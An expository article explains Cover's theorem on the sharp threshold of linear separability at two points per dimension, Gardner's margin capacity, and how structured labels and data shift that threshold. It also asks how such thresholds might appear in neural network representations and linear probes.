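# Sharp thresholds in linear separability and whether they appear in the learned representations of neural networks

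## Labelings, linear classifiers and sharp thresholds

A linear classifier sorts points into two groups with one flat boundary. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, in three it is a plane, and in general it is a *hyperplane*, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine from 1958, sorted its inputs this way by comparing their weighted sum with a cut-off. Engineers soon wanted to know how many of the possible sortings of a set of points one such unit could produce. In high dimensions, as the number of points grows, that fraction falls from nearly all to nearly none over a relatively narrow range.

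Each corner of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), can be labeled plus or minus, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible labelings. For 14 of them, a single line can separate the pluses from the minuses. The two exceptions give opposite corners the same sign. One is the XOR pattern ("exclusive or"), which is plus when exactly one coordinate is 1, and the other is its complement. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) states the same result in terms of logic: of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables, only these two are not threshold functions. The count is still 14 if one point is moved inside the triangle formed by the other three, but the two exceptions are then the labelings that give the inner point one sign and the outer three the other.

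Each assignment of pluses and minuses to a fixed set of points is a *labeling* (older papers say "dichotomy"). A labeling is *realisable* if some classifier of the given kind reproduces it without error. For linear classifiers, this means that some list of weights w and cut-off t satisfy w·x > t at every plus point and w·x < t at every minus point. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) reviews a standard way to remove the cut-off, which is to append a coordinate equal to 1 to every point. The cut-off then becomes one more weight, and the hyperplane passes through the origin. The dimension d below must count that extra coordinate for the numbers to be correct, so a line free to lie anywhere in the plane has d = 3.

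The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them, the shape a rubber band would take around pins in a board. Two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not overlap. XOR is not linearly separable because each class's hull is a diagonal of the square, and the diagonals cross at the centre. A linear function that separated the classes would be above the cut-off at both ends of one diagonal and below it at both ends of the other, so it would have to be both above and below the cut-off at the centre, which is impossible. Conversely, a linear boundary can always separate two finite sets whose hulls are disjoint. This follows from the separating hyperplane theorem, which Chan (2020) presents in lecture slides on linear separability.

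### Every labeling, half of them, or this one

Points in d dimensions are in *general position* when every set of d or fewer is linearly independent. For free lines in the plane, this just rules out three points on one line. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls the condition rather weak, which is true for random points. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, noted that independent random draws satisfy it with probability one as long as no hyperplane through the origin has a positive probability of containing a point. The *load*, α = N/d, is the number of points N per dimension.

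People often confuse three questions about N. One is how many points a linear classifier can have if it must be able to realise *every* labeling of them. For points in general position the answer is N = d. With d + 1 points some labeling always fails, wherever the points lie, because any k + 2 points in k dimensions (four points in the plane, for example) can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, a result called Radon's theorem. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest N for which at least one set of N points has all its labelings realisable. For linear classifiers with d weights it equals d. It matters in learning theory because it characterises how many examples a learner needs, as the textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* explains.

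For points in general position, *half* of the labelings are realisable at N = 2d, and the corresponding load, α = 2, is called the *separation capacity*. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) reports that the realisable fraction is 1 up to d points, exactly one half at 2d, and tends to 0 as the number of points grows. For lines in the plane that need not pass through the origin, 22 of 32 labelings are realisable for five points, 32 of 64 for six, and 92 of 1,024 for ten. Häberle and Bölcskei stress that separation capacity and VC dimension differ in kind as well as in size. One arrangement of points for which every labeling is realisable is enough to establish a VC dimension, whereas separation capacity concerns almost all arrangements but requires only half of the labelings to be realisable.

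These figures depend on the points being in general position. The eight corners of a cube, with d = 4, have a load of exactly 2, so half of their 256 labelings, or 128, would be realisable if the corners were in general position. Only 104 are, because the four corners of each face lie in a common plane.

Someone with actual data usually wants to know whether one particular labeling is realisable, and no count can settle that. A hundred points in the plane, a load above 33, are separable if the plus points all lie to the left of the minus points, while XOR is not separable at a load of 4/3. A solver can settle the question by finding weights that satisfy a set of linear inequalities or showing that none exist. Skaf (2005), in example code for a textbook on convex optimisation, draws ten points of one class and six of another and looks for weights a and a cut-off b with a·x − b ≥ 1 on the one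 class and a·x − b ≤ −1 on the other. Requiring 1 rather than just a positive number rules out no separable labeling, because any separating weights and cut-off can be multiplied by a number large enough to meet the stricter requirement.

*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* shows this confusion when it claims that a line in the plane "can correctly separate at most 4 points in general position". Four is 2d without the extra coordinate that lets the line miss the origin, so it is the number of points at which lines *through the origin* realise half of the labelings. It isn't a maximum in any sense, because lines fail to separate some labelings of four points and can separate some labelings of four thousand. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) also speaks of separating "at most" twice as many patterns as dimensions,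 but it is describing random labels in the limit of large dimension, where the shorthand is fair.

### Crossing the boundary from either side

Adding points can make a labeling unrealisable, because new points can only enlarge the hulls of the two classes. Once the hulls overlap, adding more points cannot make the set separable again. Adding dimensions can. For example, if each corner of the square gets a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two, then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 at both plus corners of the XOR pattern and 0 at both minus corners, so the plane where it equals one half separates them. Cover treated such mappings in general, with products of coordinates as his main example. The same counts apply after the mapping as long as the mapped points are in general position. This condition matters because a new coordinate that is only a weighted sum of the old ones makes no additional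 labelings separable.

For 1,000 points in general position, the fraction of labelings that are realisable rises mostly near d = 500. It is below 0.1% at d = 450 and above 99.9% at d = 550. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* describes raising the dimension "by orders of magnitude", but a much smaller increase is enough here.

### Sharp, as opposed to steep

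Any single sequence of labelled points loses linear separability abruptly. The first N points are separable, the next point makes them inseparable, and adding more points cannot restore separability. The value of N varies between sequences. Cover took random points with random labels and found that the mean and median of N are both 2d. More interestingly, the values of N cluster tightly around 2d.

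*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes on the result, has a formula for large systems that makes the clustering visible. In the present notation,

fraction realisable ≈ ½ [1 + erf((2d − N)/√(2N))],

where erf is the S-shaped error function that belongs to the bell curve. At d = 100, the fraction falls from 90% to 10% as N goes from about 183 to 219. That is a window of 36 points, or loads from 1.83 to 2.19. At d = 10,000 the same fall takes some 360 points, but those cover only the loads from 1.98 to 2.02. So the window gets wider in points and narrower relative to the system. It is the narrowing that makes this a *sharp threshold*: a change in probability from near 1 to near 0 over a range that shrinks, relative to the system's size, as the system grows. Cover put it as a limit. Fix any small margin ε > 0 and let d grow. The probability that a random labeling is separable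 tends to 1 at 2d(1 − ε) points and to 0 at 2d(1 + ε), and at 2d itself it stays at one half.

The definition needs the limit because at any finite d the fraction takes intermediate values over some span of loads, and how steep the drop looks depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Suppose some other quantity fell from 90% to 10% between loads of 1.98 and 2.02 at both d = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000. Its curve would be steep, but it would not have a sharp threshold, because the span would not narrow as d grew. The curve for lines in the plane slopes gently (at a load of 3, one labeling in seven is still realisable), yet it belongs to a family that has a sharp threshold. Sharpness is a property of the family, so a steep curve from a single network is not evidence of it. An experimenter has to repeat the measurement at several sizes and see whether the span narrows.

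### Fitting points and being right about new ones

Everything so far concerns labels that the classifier has already seen. Fitting those labels doesn't guarantee that it will label a new point correctly, as the square shows. Suppose a classifier has seen three corners, with minus at (0,0) and (0,1) and plus at (1,0). Some lines that fit all three put a plus at (1,1) and others put a minus there, so the three labels don't determine the fourth. If the labels are instead minus at (0,0) and plus at both (0,1) and (1,0), every line that fits them puts a plus at (1,1), which is wrong if the true rule is XOR.

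Cover calculated the probability that a new point is *ambiguous* in this sense, meaning that hyperplanes which agree on all the old points disagree on the new one, with every realisable labeling of the old points weighted equally. In the limit of large d, this probability is 1 at every load up to 2. Above 2 it is 1/(α − 1), in the form Häberle and Bölcskei give, so it is still one half at three points per dimension and one tenth at eleven. Below a load of 2, a classifier can fit practically any labels because the data barely constrain it, and for the same reason the fit alone does not determine how new points should be labeled.

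This result is more pessimistic than practice would suggest because, as Cover explained, his calculation leaves out the tendency of real categories to cluster and the use of training procedures that place the boundary midway between the two groups. An ambiguous point can still get the right label if the learner has a good way of choosing among the hyperplanes that fit.

### From points to networks

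A neural network passes its input through a series of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (replacing negative values with zero, for example) and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. At each layer, an image or a sentence is represented by a vector of activations, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. This vector is the input's *learned representation* at that layer. A hidden layer can supply a coordinate like the product in the XOR example, and the network can learn a useful one during training.

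A network's final step is usually a *linear readout*, which turns the last representation into outputs. Whatever the network is to tell apart must therefore be linearly separable, or close to it, in that representation. A *linear probe* is a separate linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations recorded at some layer of a frozen network. An accurate probe shows that a hyperplane can read some property from the activations, but the network may not use that property. The load also matters, because a probe trained on 1,000 inputs at a layer with 1,000 units can fit any labels, even random ones, if the activations are in general position. Only its accuracy on inputs left out of training is informative.

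The counts above also assume fixed points and random labels. Neither assumption holds in a trained network, where training moves the representations in response to the labels. The idea that the threshold "carries over" to networks could mean at least four things, so it needs a precise definition before anyone can test it.

A sharp threshold in a neural network could mean a threshold in the features, which is the load at which most labelings of one layer's activations stop being realisable when the network is frozen. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) starts from Cover's capacity for isolated points and develops a theory of *manifolds*, where all the representations of an object, such as every view of a dog, have to fall on the same side of the hyperplane. It could also mean a threshold in the whole network's ability to fit its training data. In that case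 all the weights are free to change, and the natural yardstick is the total number of parameters instead of the width of one layer.

A threshold might also appear in the output vectors. Many systems turn an input into a vector of fixed size and score each possible answer by an inner product with that vector. The right and wrong answers to all inputs then form a table of pluses and minuses, and some tables may need more dimensions than the vector has. Another possibility is that a threshold appears during training, as the representation changes while N and d stay fixed. A labeling that no hyperplane could realise in the activations after a thousand steps may become realisable after ten thousand, and a task score that depended on it might then jump.

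## Why the change comes at two points per dimension

The counts given so far, such as 14 of 16 labelings for the corners of a square and 92 of 1,024 for ten points in the plane, all come from one formula. The derivation consists mostly of adding points one at a time. Thomas Cover gave the argument below in his 1964 report and published it in a paper in 1965, the year usually given for the theorem.

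### Adding one point

Let C(N, d) be the number of labelings of N points in general position that a hyperplane through the origin can realise in d dimensions, where d already counts any cut-off. When a new point is added, every realisable labeling of the old points extends to it in at least one way, because a hyperplane that realises the labeling also gives the new point a label. Some labelings extend in both ways, so C(N + 1, d) equals C(N, d) plus the number of old labelings that do.

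A labeling of the old points leaves the new point free exactly when some hyperplane *through the new point* realises that labeling. If there is such a hyperplane, tilting it slightly one way makes the new point a plus and tilting it slightly the other way makes it a minus, and a small enough tilt doesn't reach any of the old points. For the converse, suppose one hyperplane fits the old labels and makes the new point a plus, while another fits them and makes it a minus. If we gradually blend the first hyperplane's weights into the second's, every blend still fits the old labels, because an average of two solutions to a set of linear inequalities is also a solution. The new point changes sides during the blend, and at that moment the hyperplane passes through it.

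Passing through a given point x costs one dimension. The weights must satisfy w·x = 0, so they lie in a subspace with d − 1 dimensions, and only the projections of the old points onto that subspace affect the labels. Those projections are again in general position, so hyperplanes through x realise C(N, d − 1) labelings of the old points. Hence

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

One point can take either label, so C(1, d) = 2. In one dimension the hyperplane is the origin, and the only choice is which side to call plus, so C(N, 1) = 2 for any N. The rule then gives every other entry below as the sum of the entry above it and that entry's left-hand neighbour.

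| Points N | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | All labelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 64 |

The four corners of a square are the case N = 4, d = 3. A line can produce all 8 labelings of the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). For 6 of these, the fourth corner, (1,1), can take either label. In the other 2, (1,0) and (0,1) share a label and (0,0) has the opposite one, so every line that separates them gives (1,1) the same label as (1,0) and (0,1). Each of the 8 labelings therefore extends to the square in at least one way, and 6 extend in a second way, which gives 8 + 6 = 14. The two missing labelings, in which (1,1) has the opposite label from (1,0) and (0,1), are XOR and its complement.

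The rule is the one that generates Pascal's triangle. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* unrolls it: going back two points gives the coefficients 1, 2, 1, going back three gives 1, 3, 3, 1, and going all the way back to a single point gives

C(N, d) = 2 Σ binom(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1,

where binom(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N − 1. For the square this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. As long as N is no larger than d, the sum takes in a whole row of the triangle and equals 2ᴺ, so every labeling is realisable. Beyond that it grows only as a power of N, while the total number of labelings keeps doubling.

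### The same fraction in coin tosses

Dividing the count by 2ᴺ gives the fraction of labelings that are realisable. This fraction equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads, because binom(N − 1, k) of the 2ᴺ⁻¹ possible toss sequences have exactly k heads.

At N = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses. Because this number is odd, either heads or tails, but not both, must come up at most d − 1 times. The coin is fair, so each case has probability exactly one half. This holds for lines in the plane and in a million dimensions. *Solvable Model for the Linear Separability of Structured Data* (2021) calls this unusual, because the midpoint of a transition normally shifts with the size of the system, whereas here it stays at a load of 2.

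The change is steeper in higher dimensions. As the load rises from 1.6 to 2.4 points per dimension, the fraction falls from 0.85 to 0.20 when d = 10 (16 and 24 points), and from about 0.999 to about 0.005 when d = 100 (160 and 240 points). This is because the number of heads in N − 1 coin tosses averages (N − 1)/2 and typically differs from that average by only about √N/2. The fraction is therefore far from both 0 and 1 only when N/2 is within a few multiples of √N/2 of d.

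The coin tosses also explain why sequences of randomly labelled points lose separability close to 2d points. Cover showed that the number of points reached before separability fails has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads. Its mean is 2d and its standard deviation is √(2d).

### Regions, hemispheres and earlier proofs

Cover gave a new proof of a count that was already known. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) traces it to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended it to d dimensions later that century. Both were counting the regions into which N hyperplanes through the origin divide space. This is equivalent to counting realisable labelings because each data point x defines a hyperplane in the space of *weights*, made up of all w with w·x = 0. Crossing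 that hyperplane changes only the label of x. Two weight vectors therefore give every point the same label exactly when they lie in the same region, so each region corresponds to one realisable labeling.

J. G. Wendel derived the formula in 1962 while working out the probability that N random points on a sphere all lie in one hemisphere. Reflecting every minus point through the origin turns this into a question about labels, because a hyperplane realises the labeling if and only if the reflected set lies entirely on one side of it. Four random points on an ordinary sphere thus share a hemisphere with probability 14/16, the same fraction as for the square. Wendel also noticed the match with coin tosses, but could see no direct correspondence between tosses and points that would make it obvious.

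Experiments had also produced the figure of two points per weight before anyone connected it to the theorem. In his report, Cover credits J. Koford with conjecturing an average of 2d, and says the calculation agrees with experiments by Koford and R. Brown on adaptive linear units.

### Gardner's shrinking set of solutions

In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same threshold by taking one random labeling and asking how many hyperplanes realise it, whereas Cover had counted the labelings that some hyperplane realises. Her method also works when the hyperplane must clear every point by a given margin. Cover's count can't include this condition, because general position doesn't depend on distances.

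Only the direction of a weight vector affects the labels, so each classifier corresponds to a point on a sphere. The lecture notes *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025) describe how the set of solutions shrinks as data are added. With no data, every point on the sphere is a solution. Each labelled point then rules out the half-sphere of weight vectors that would mislabel it, and the solutions are the intersection of the remaining half-spheres. The first labelled point removes exactly half the sphere, and a later one may remove any share of what is left, from none to all of it. The surviving set is always convex, which makes it easy for an algorithm to find a solution if there is one. The threshold therefore reflects whether solutions exist rather than how hard they are to find.

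The average share of the sphere that survives does not change abruptly at a load of 2. Each weight vector realises exactly one labeling, except on the boundaries between regions, which have no volume. The shares of all 2ᴺ labelings therefore add up to 1, and their average is 2⁻ᴺ at every load. The average over only the realisable labelings has no abrupt change at a load of 2 either. Cover and Efron showed that it is 1/C(N, d), which is one fourteenth for the square and 2⁻⁽²ᵈ⁻¹⁾ at N = 2d.

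A few labelings with unusually large shares dominate the average, so it can be far from the typical share. The same happens with a simpler quantity that grows by half or shrinks by half at each step, with equal chances. Its average never changes, yet after 100 steps its typical value is less than a millionth of its starting value. The *logarithm* of such a quantity is a sum of many small contributions, and for large systems it comes out nearly the same every time. Gardner therefore averaged the logarithm of the surviving volume.

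To do this she used the *replica method*, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, but averaging the n-th power of the volume is manageable when n is a whole number, because that power describes n copies of the classifier that must all fit the same points. The method finds a formula for whole n and extends it to n = 0, where it yields the average logarithm. The calculation also gives the typical overlap q between two solutions picked at random. With no data, q is 0 because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. As points are added, the solutions become more alike and q rises. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) locates the capacity where q reaches 1. Below that load the volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, and above it the volume falls faster than any exponential.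 With no margin required, the capacity is α = 2.

### The price of a margin

To state Gardner's formula, choose units in which a random point typically lies a distance of 1 from a hyperplane drawn without regard to it. The points themselves are then about √d from the origin. If the hyperplane must clear every point by at least m, the capacity is

α_c(m) = 1 / [(1 + m²)Φ(m) + mφ(m)],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at m and Φ is the area under it to the left of m. At m = 0 the bracket is one half, which gives 2 again. At m = 0.1 the capacity is already down to 1.71, at m = 0.5 it is 0.96, and at m = 1 it is about 0.52. That last margin may seem small, as it is only 1% of a point's distance from the origin when d = 10,000. But it brings the capacity down to about one point for every two dimensions, a load at which a classifier with no margin to keep could realise every labeling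 there is.

Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, found a way to get the formula in a few lines. Reflect the minus points as before, so that the requirement becomes w·x ≥ m for every point, with w of length 1. The weight vector with the largest margin is a weighted sum of the data points, and only points that sit exactly at the margin contribute to it. Now look at one point x. The contributions of all the other points give it a score z, which for large d follows the standard bell curve. If z is at least m, the point has cleared the margin without help and contributes nothing. If z is smaller, its own contribution has to make up the shortfall, m − z. Adding the squares of these contributions over all N points has to reproduce the length of w, and that requires

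1/α = average of (m − z)², counting only cases where z < m.

Working out this average for the bell curve gives the bracket in Gardner's formula.

The shortcut wrongly assumes that the size of each point's contribution is independent of the data. Applying the same assumption to the length of w in another way gives a contradictory formula. Clark and Sompolinsky show that the first version still gives the right result because of a symmetry of the problem. They confirm the result with the *cavity method*, which tracks how the solution changes when one point or one dimension is added.

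Their calculation also suggests an intuitive reason for the number two. When the required margin is close to zero, the influence of the other points alone gives each point an even chance of landing on the correct side. The remaining half of the points end up on the boundary, and each uses up one of the d adjustable weights. The weights therefore run out when N/2 = d, or N = 2d. The arithmetic is the same in the coin-toss version, where the sequence ends at the d-th head.

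Gardner's use of the replica method was not a proof, because a formula derived for whole numbers of copies may not hold when extended to zero. Mathematicians have since proved the formula. *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) credits earlier work with the proof and states a theorem that, for every margin m of zero or more and any fixed load above α_c(m), with overwhelming probability no weight vector meets the requirement.

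### What the number two depends on

Cover's derivation uses general position when it projects the old points onto a smaller subspace and counts C(N, d − 1) labelings there. If any set of d or fewer points is linearly dependent, the count can only go down, and Häberle and Bölcskei give bounds on it. Let r be the dimension of the space the points span, and let s be the largest number such that *every* set of s points is linearly independent. When s is smaller than r, the number of realisable labelings lies strictly between C(N, s) and C(N, r). For the cube's corners, r = 4 and s = 3, so the bounds are 58 and 128, and the actual count is 104. If the points all lie in a smaller subspace but are in general position within it, the theorem applies unchanged with the smaller dimension, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* notes. For example, if each point has a thousand measurements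 but the points span only 50 dimensions, the threshold is at 100 points.

C(N, d) is the same for any N points in general position, however far from random, but separability of half the labelings means an even chance of separability only if every labeling is equally likely. That requires labels that have nothing to do with the points. *Solvable Model for the Linear Separability of Structured Data* tests this on images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels so that d = 100, with a little noise added to secure general position. With shuffled labels, the fraction of separable subsets followed Cover's curve almost perfectly, even though pictures of digits look nothing like random points. The transition was in a very different place with the true labels, because images of the same digit resemble each other.

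The result also applies only to exact fit, and a classifier that is allowed a few mistakes has no such sharp threshold at a load of 2. For the square, allowing one error makes all 16 labelings acceptable. With 2,200 randomly labelled points in 1,000 dimensions, a load of 2.2, the chance of a perfect fit is about one in 100,000. But with 400 of the points set aside, the other 1,800 are almost certainly separable. A hyperplane that fits those 1,800 will also get about half of the 400 right by chance, for a total of about 2,000 correct labels. The best achievable accuracy on all 2,200 points is therefore at least about 91%, even though a perfect fit is practically impossible.

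## How structure in labels and data moves the boundary

The threshold of two points per dimension assumes that the points are in general position and that every labeling is equally likely. Real data usually violate both assumptions. The pixels of a photograph are correlated, near-copies of the photograph show the same thing, and its label depends on what it shows. If we drop the assumptions one at a time, the change from separable to inseparable usually stays sharp, but the number of points per dimension at which it happens can be well below 2 or far above it.

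Structure in the labels causes most of the shift in the boundary. Labels are *random* if each is set by a coin toss, regardless of the point, and *learnable* if they follow a rule that also holds for points the classifier has not seen. Cover's threshold applies to random labels, but most tasks people care about are at least partly learnable.

### Labels that depend on the points

Statisticians met this question in logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a label. It models the log-odds of a plus as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and fitting it means finding the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If a hyperplane separates the data, no such weights exist, because doubling any set of separating weights makes every observed label more probable, and repeated doubling brings the probabilities closer to 1 without ever reaching it.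 If the two classes overlap, every choice of weights puts some point on the wrong side, and large multiples of those weights make that point's label very improbable, so the best weights are finite. Apart from borderline cases, which have probability zero for random inputs of the kind below, a finite estimate exists exactly when the data are not separable.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when this happens for inputs that follow a bell curve in every direction and labels that the logistic model itself generates. Let γ be the standard deviation of the log-odds from point to point, which measures how much the inputs say about the labels. At γ = 0 the labels are coin tosses. At γ = 1 even the true rule predicts only about two thirds of them, and at γ = 10 it predicts all but about 5.5%. If neither label is more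 common overall, the critical load α_c satisfies

1/α_c = the smallest value, over all t, of the average of (tV − Z)², counting only cases where Z < tV.

Here V is a point's coordinate along the true direction multiplied by its label, so V is positive when the label agrees with the rule. Z is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

This is the formula Clark and Sompolinsky derived for Gardner's capacity, with the fixed margin m replaced by tV, which varies from point to point. A negative t means that the classifier puts some of its weight on the true direction. The required margin is then negative for every point that agrees with the rule, so the other d − 1 directions can get such a point slightly wrong and the classifier will still get it right. For a point that goes against the rule, the required margin is positive, so the other directions have to outweigh the true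 direction's contribution. Minimizing over t gives the best tradeoff between the two kinds of point.

Without any signal, V is negative as often as positive, so leaning in the "true" direction gains nothing. The best t is 0, the average is one half, and the threshold is Cover's 2 points per dimension. The threshold is still only about 2.3 at signal strength γ = 1, but it reaches about 10 at γ = 10 and grows without limit as γ increases.

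The full formula has a second adjustable term for the classifier's cut-off, which matters when one label is more common. Suppose 90% of the labels are pluses, assigned independently of the points. Moving the cut-off can make most points easier to classify correctly and a few harder. Candès and Sur put the boundary for this case at d/N = 0.255, or about 3.9 points per dimension. The labels therefore stay separable at nearly twice Cover's load, even though they can't be predicted from the inputs. This gain comes entirely from the cut-off, because a hyperplane that had to pass through the origin of the same cloud would still fail at 2 points per dimension.

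Candès and Sur checked the formula by simulating 50 data sets of 4,000 points for each setting and testing whether a hyperplane could separate the two classes in each. When 90% of the labels were the same, every data set was separable when d/N was above 0.28 (a load below about 3.6), and none was when d/N was below 0.24 (a load above about 4.2). They also proved that the uncertain range of d/N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the same rate as Cover's window, so the threshold is just as sharp when the labels depend on the points.

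When labels depend on the inputs, the threshold also depends on the shape of the input distribution, which Cover could ignore. *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Tang and Ye, 2020) extended the result to other models of the label probabilities and to inputs whose direction is random but whose length follows some other distribution. With coin-toss labels, the lengths don't affect whether a hyperplane through the origin can separate the classes. With a strong signal (γ = 9) and 1,000 points, the load at which half of the simulated data sets were separable ranged from about 3.2 to 9.1, depending on the distribution of lengths. With a weak signal (γ = 1), it was between 2.2 and 2.3 for all the same distributions. For log-normal lengths, which are occasionally enormous and violate one of the theorem's conditions, the formula predicted a threshold of 2.2 at γ = 9, but the simulations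 gave 2.8.

### Rules with exceptions

In the logistic model, labels that go against the rule occur mostly near the true boundary, where both labels are about equally likely. In other data, exceptions can occur far from it too. For example, English forms the past tense of "jump" by a rule, but the past tense of "go" has to be memorised. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) models such exceptions with random inputs whose labels follow a linear rule, except for a fraction ε set by a fair coin toss. A coin toss agrees with the rule half of the time, so exceptions make up a fraction ε/2 of all labels.

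They studied the *hinge loss*, a training objective that penalises a classifier for each point that does not clear the boundary by a fixed amount. When the penalty on large weights is vanishingly small, a classifier trained this way makes no errors on its training data as long as the data are separable. The threshold α is the solution of

1/α = ½ − ((1 − ε)/π) · arctan(α(1 − ε)/π).

| Share of random labels ε | Threshold (points per dimension) |
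|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 |
| 0.001 | 18.6 |
| 0 | none |

When the random share ε is small, the threshold is close to (2π²/3ε)^(1/3), so cutting ε to an eighth only doubles the threshold.

The cube root comes from a trade-off. Let s be the weight that the classifier puts on the rule's direction, relative to its weight on everything else. When s is large, the other directions matter only for those rule-following points that lie within about 1/s of the rule's boundary. Few points lie that close, and together they add about 2/(3πs) to 1/α. An exception typically lies at a distance of about 1 on the wrong side, so the other directions have to offset an error of about s. Its contribution to 1/α grows with the square of that error, and all the exceptions together add about εs²/2. A larger s therefore shrinks the first term and increases the second. Their sum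 is smallest when s is proportional to ε^(−1/3), which makes both terms proportional to ε^(1/3). The threshold is the reciprocal of the sum, so it is proportional to ε^(−1/3). The two terms come from applying Candès and Sur's minimum to labels of this kind, and working it out exactly gives the equation of Farné and colleagues.

If there are no exceptions, the rule separates the data no matter how large s gets, so there is no threshold. But any fixed share of exceptions, however small, leads to a finite threshold.

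The threshold also depends on where the exceptions are. At ε = 0.1, exceptions make up 5% of the labels and the threshold is 3.8. In the logistic model at γ = 10, they make up about 5.5%, yet the threshold is about 10. The logistic exceptions lie close to the boundary, where a slight tilt of the hyperplane can put them on the correct side. So a task's error rate under the best linear rule does not determine its threshold.

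A rule does not help with every kind of fit. Farné and colleagues found that with the *square loss*, whose target is a score of exactly +1 or −1 at each point, the threshold stays at one point per dimension for every positive ε. A perfect fit then requires solving N linear equations with d unknowns, which is generally impossible once N exceeds d, whatever the labels. Separation requires only inequalities, and a rule can satisfy many of those at once.

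Fitting the exceptions also hurts generalization. At ε = 0.1 and a load of about 2.2, a linear classifier can fit every label, including the random ones, but Farné and colleagues found no strength of the penalty on large weights at which it both recalled the random labels and applied the rule well to new points. The true rule gets half of the random labels wrong, so a classifier that recalls them all must differ from that rule.

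### How many dimensions the data really use

Data often occupy fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. The number of coordinates is the *nominal* dimension, and the number that governs separability is the *effective* dimension. If all points lie in one subspace, the effective dimension is the dimension of that subspace, as the previous section explained. Different points may also lie in different subspaces. For example, each signal may combine a few components from a large set, and different signals may use different components.

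Häberle and Bölcskei extended Cover's theory to such data. The separation capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any part of the data set's range that has nonzero volume, where volume is measured in the data's own dimension. For signals that each combine at most s components from a stock, the capacity is 2s regardless of the stock's size.

In the smallest example, every point lies on one of the two axes of a plane, so s = 1. A line through the origin gives all points on one half of an axis the same label and all points on the other half the opposite label. The labeling therefore depends only on which half of each axis is plus. If both axes have points, four labelings are realisable, however many points there are, whereas Cover's count for N points in general position in the plane is 2N.

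Curvature can raise capacity, because capacity depends on the number of dimensions the data span, which may be much larger than the number of directions in which a point can move along the data set. A circle around the origin is one-dimensional, but any piece of it spans the plane, so its capacity is 4 rather than 2. The effect can be much larger for the curve of points (1, t, t², …, t^(d−1)), which is also one-dimensional. Any d different points on it are linearly independent, so it has Cover's full capacity of 2d.

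This capacity can be quite pessimistic because it has to hold for almost every set of points, including sets that fall entirely within the component with the lowest capacity. For example, if a thousand axes have one point each, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings are realisable, but the capacity is still 2 because ten points could also all lie on the same axis. Häberle and Bölcskei's finer counts do depend on how many points each component has.

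This example also shows that the threshold can lose its sharpness. Suppose N points fall at random on M axes and get random labels. The set stays separable until two points on the same axis impose contradictory constraints on the hyperplane, which is a version of the birthday problem. For large M, the probability that the set is still separable is about e^(−N²/4M). With 10,000 axes, it falls from 90% to 10% as N goes from about 65 to 303, and with a million axes, as N goes from about 650 to 3,030. The ratio between the two values of N stays the same, so the change never becomes a step. Cover's threshold is sharp because each point interacts with many shared dimensions, whereas in a patchwork of tiny components a single conflict between two points is enough to make the set inseparable.

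### Real images with random labels

Many results in this field assume inputs that follow a bell curve. When the labels are random, images in general position have the same threshold as such inputs, as the test with shuffled MNIST labels illustrated. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) extended this match to the whole curve of *training loss*, the average penalty that the best linear classifier incurs at each load. Unlike the threshold alone, the curve shows how badly the fit fails at loads where perfect separation is impossible.

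Their theorems cover data that form any number of Gaussian clouds, as long as all clouds have the same shape and orientation and the training objective is convex and treats the two labels alike. The centres of the clouds make no difference, because each label is a fair coin toss whichever cloud the point is in. If the classifier pays no penalty for large weights and the data span all d dimensions, the shape of the clouds doesn't matter either, because the classifier can undo any stretching of the data by shrinking the corresponding weight. For the square loss without a penalty, the clouds don't even need to have the same shape. The loss is ½(1 − 1/α) when α, the number of points per dimension, is above one, and zero when it is below.

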